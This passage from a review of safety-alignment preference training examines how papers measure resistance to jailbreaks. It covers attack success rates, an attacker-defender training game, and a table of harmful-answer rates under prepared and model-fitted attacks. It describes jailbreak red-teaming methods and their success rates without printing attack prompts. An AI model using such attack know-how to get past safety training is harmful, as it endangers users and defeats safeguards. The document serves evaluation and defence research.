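Here $\epsilon_S$ is a change to the 1% of neurons that appear most closely tied to safety, and $\rho$ limits its size. A user who can only send messages can't make such a change. Yang and colleagues say the method is for domain shift and noisy labels, and their tests cover both. Their "attack success rate" is the share of answers to benchmark prompts that a safety judge flags. On HarmBench, with Llama-3-8B as the base model and one of their two judges, it was 41% for DPO, 2% for Dr. DPO and 0.5% for ShaPO. Because of the metric's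 name, a reader could easily take the 0.5% to mean that the model had withstood jailbreaks.

### Preference methods tested against attackers

Some methods include an attacker in training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, describes versions of DPO that train models against simulated attacks. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train two language models together. One rewrites requests and the other answers them, and both learn from a judge's preferences.

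The attacker earns a reward if the defender complies when the original request is harmful, or deflects when it is harmless. Rewarding the attacker for deflections discourages the defender from refusing everything. Paulus and colleagues chose these rules over simply reversing the defender's reward because, with a reversed reward, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish.

They report that the resulting model resists strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. Adaptive attacks are the appropriate test for a claim about attackers, but a comparison with other defences doesn't establish how often the best attack would succeed. The method also focuses on natural-language attacks and leaves other kinds to separate classifiers.

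*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) is closer to a typical paper on preference training. Its variant of DPO presents training pairs from easy to hard in three stages and updates the reference model after each stage. Kumar et al. combined PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, then discarded nearly nine tenths of the pairs because the preferred answer was unsafe or the rejected one was safe. They used about 7,400 of the remaining 10,931 pairs to train each model. They started from open models whose safety training others had already removed. Because this is possible, anyone defining a threat model for open models must specify whether the attacker can alter the weights.

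Kumar and colleagues used five attacks. Two used material prepared in advance, and the other three ran a new search for weaknesses in each trained model. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three training runs. The last column is calculated from the paper's averages over all five attacks.

| Base model | Training | Benchmark requests, no attack | Two prepared attacks | Three attacks fitted to the model |
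|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | DPO | 22.2 | 32.6 | 34.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Staged | 13.9 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 38.1 | 45.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Staged | 13.3 | 18.5 | 39.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | DPO | 10.3 | 25.3 | 34.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Staged | 2.6 | 9.0 | 8.7 |

The staged method beat DPO in every column, which is good evidence that it helps against these attacks. It refused at most about 1% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. But the size of the gain depended heavily on the attack. On Qwen3-8B, its lead was 27 points under the prepared attacks and 10 points under the fitted ones, which still succeeded about 40% of the time. The fitted attacks used different requests, which may account for part of the difference.

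The Yi result calls for caution despite its low figures. Against the staged model, the fitted attacks succeeded no more often than the prepared ones, which by Carlini and colleagues' checks could mean the search was too weak. Kumar and colleagues ran one of the three attacks without restarts and call its success rates a lower bound on what a larger budget would achieve.

The fitted attacks used only 40 requests, so a single measured rate of 40% has a 95% interval of about 26% to 55%. The paper's error bars cover only variation between training runs. The judge that graded the attacks had also cleaned the training data, and the researchers checked its grades against people's only for answers to requests without an attack.

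These attacks adapted to each model, but nobody designed them specifically for the staged method. The test is therefore stronger than one with fixed prompts but weaker than the tests that broke the image defences.

### When a paper needs an adaptive test

Many of these papers aren't about resisting an adaptive attacker, so it would be a mistake to require adaptive attacks from all of them. rDPO, for example, is meant only to tolerate random label flips, so a jailbreak doesn't test it.

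However, the same reasoning can call for a different kind of adversary. If a paper claims to tolerate 20% wrong labels without saying that the errors are random, its threat model includes an attacker who chooses the most damaging 20%. Jian and Yang's tests suggest that the choice of labels matters, since the best method changed when they flipped the pairs the reward model was most certain about.

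Carlini and colleagues point out that an adversary is useful even when nobody expects an attack, because a system that withstands a determined search for failures is unlikely to fail by chance. A tail-risk paper could therefore use attacks to look for failures that a few thousand random samples would miss. But finding one wouldn't refute a claim about CVaR over ordinary prompts, because ordinary users may almost never write the attacker's prompt.

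The objection no longer holds once a paper claims resistance to jailbreaks, or recommends its method for a public chatbot on the grounds that it withstands hostile users. The computing time needed only partly excuses leaving out adaptive attacks. Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, including training, took 450 to 600 hours on a single graphics card. A model trained with a DPO variant usually has no separate filter for an attacker to get around, so rerunning existing attacks on each trained model is a reasonable minimum. This can still miss weaknesses, because training may make it harder for an automated search to find successful attacks without making the model safer.

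Researchers who can't run even that test can call their measure a harmful answer rate and state which prompts they used.
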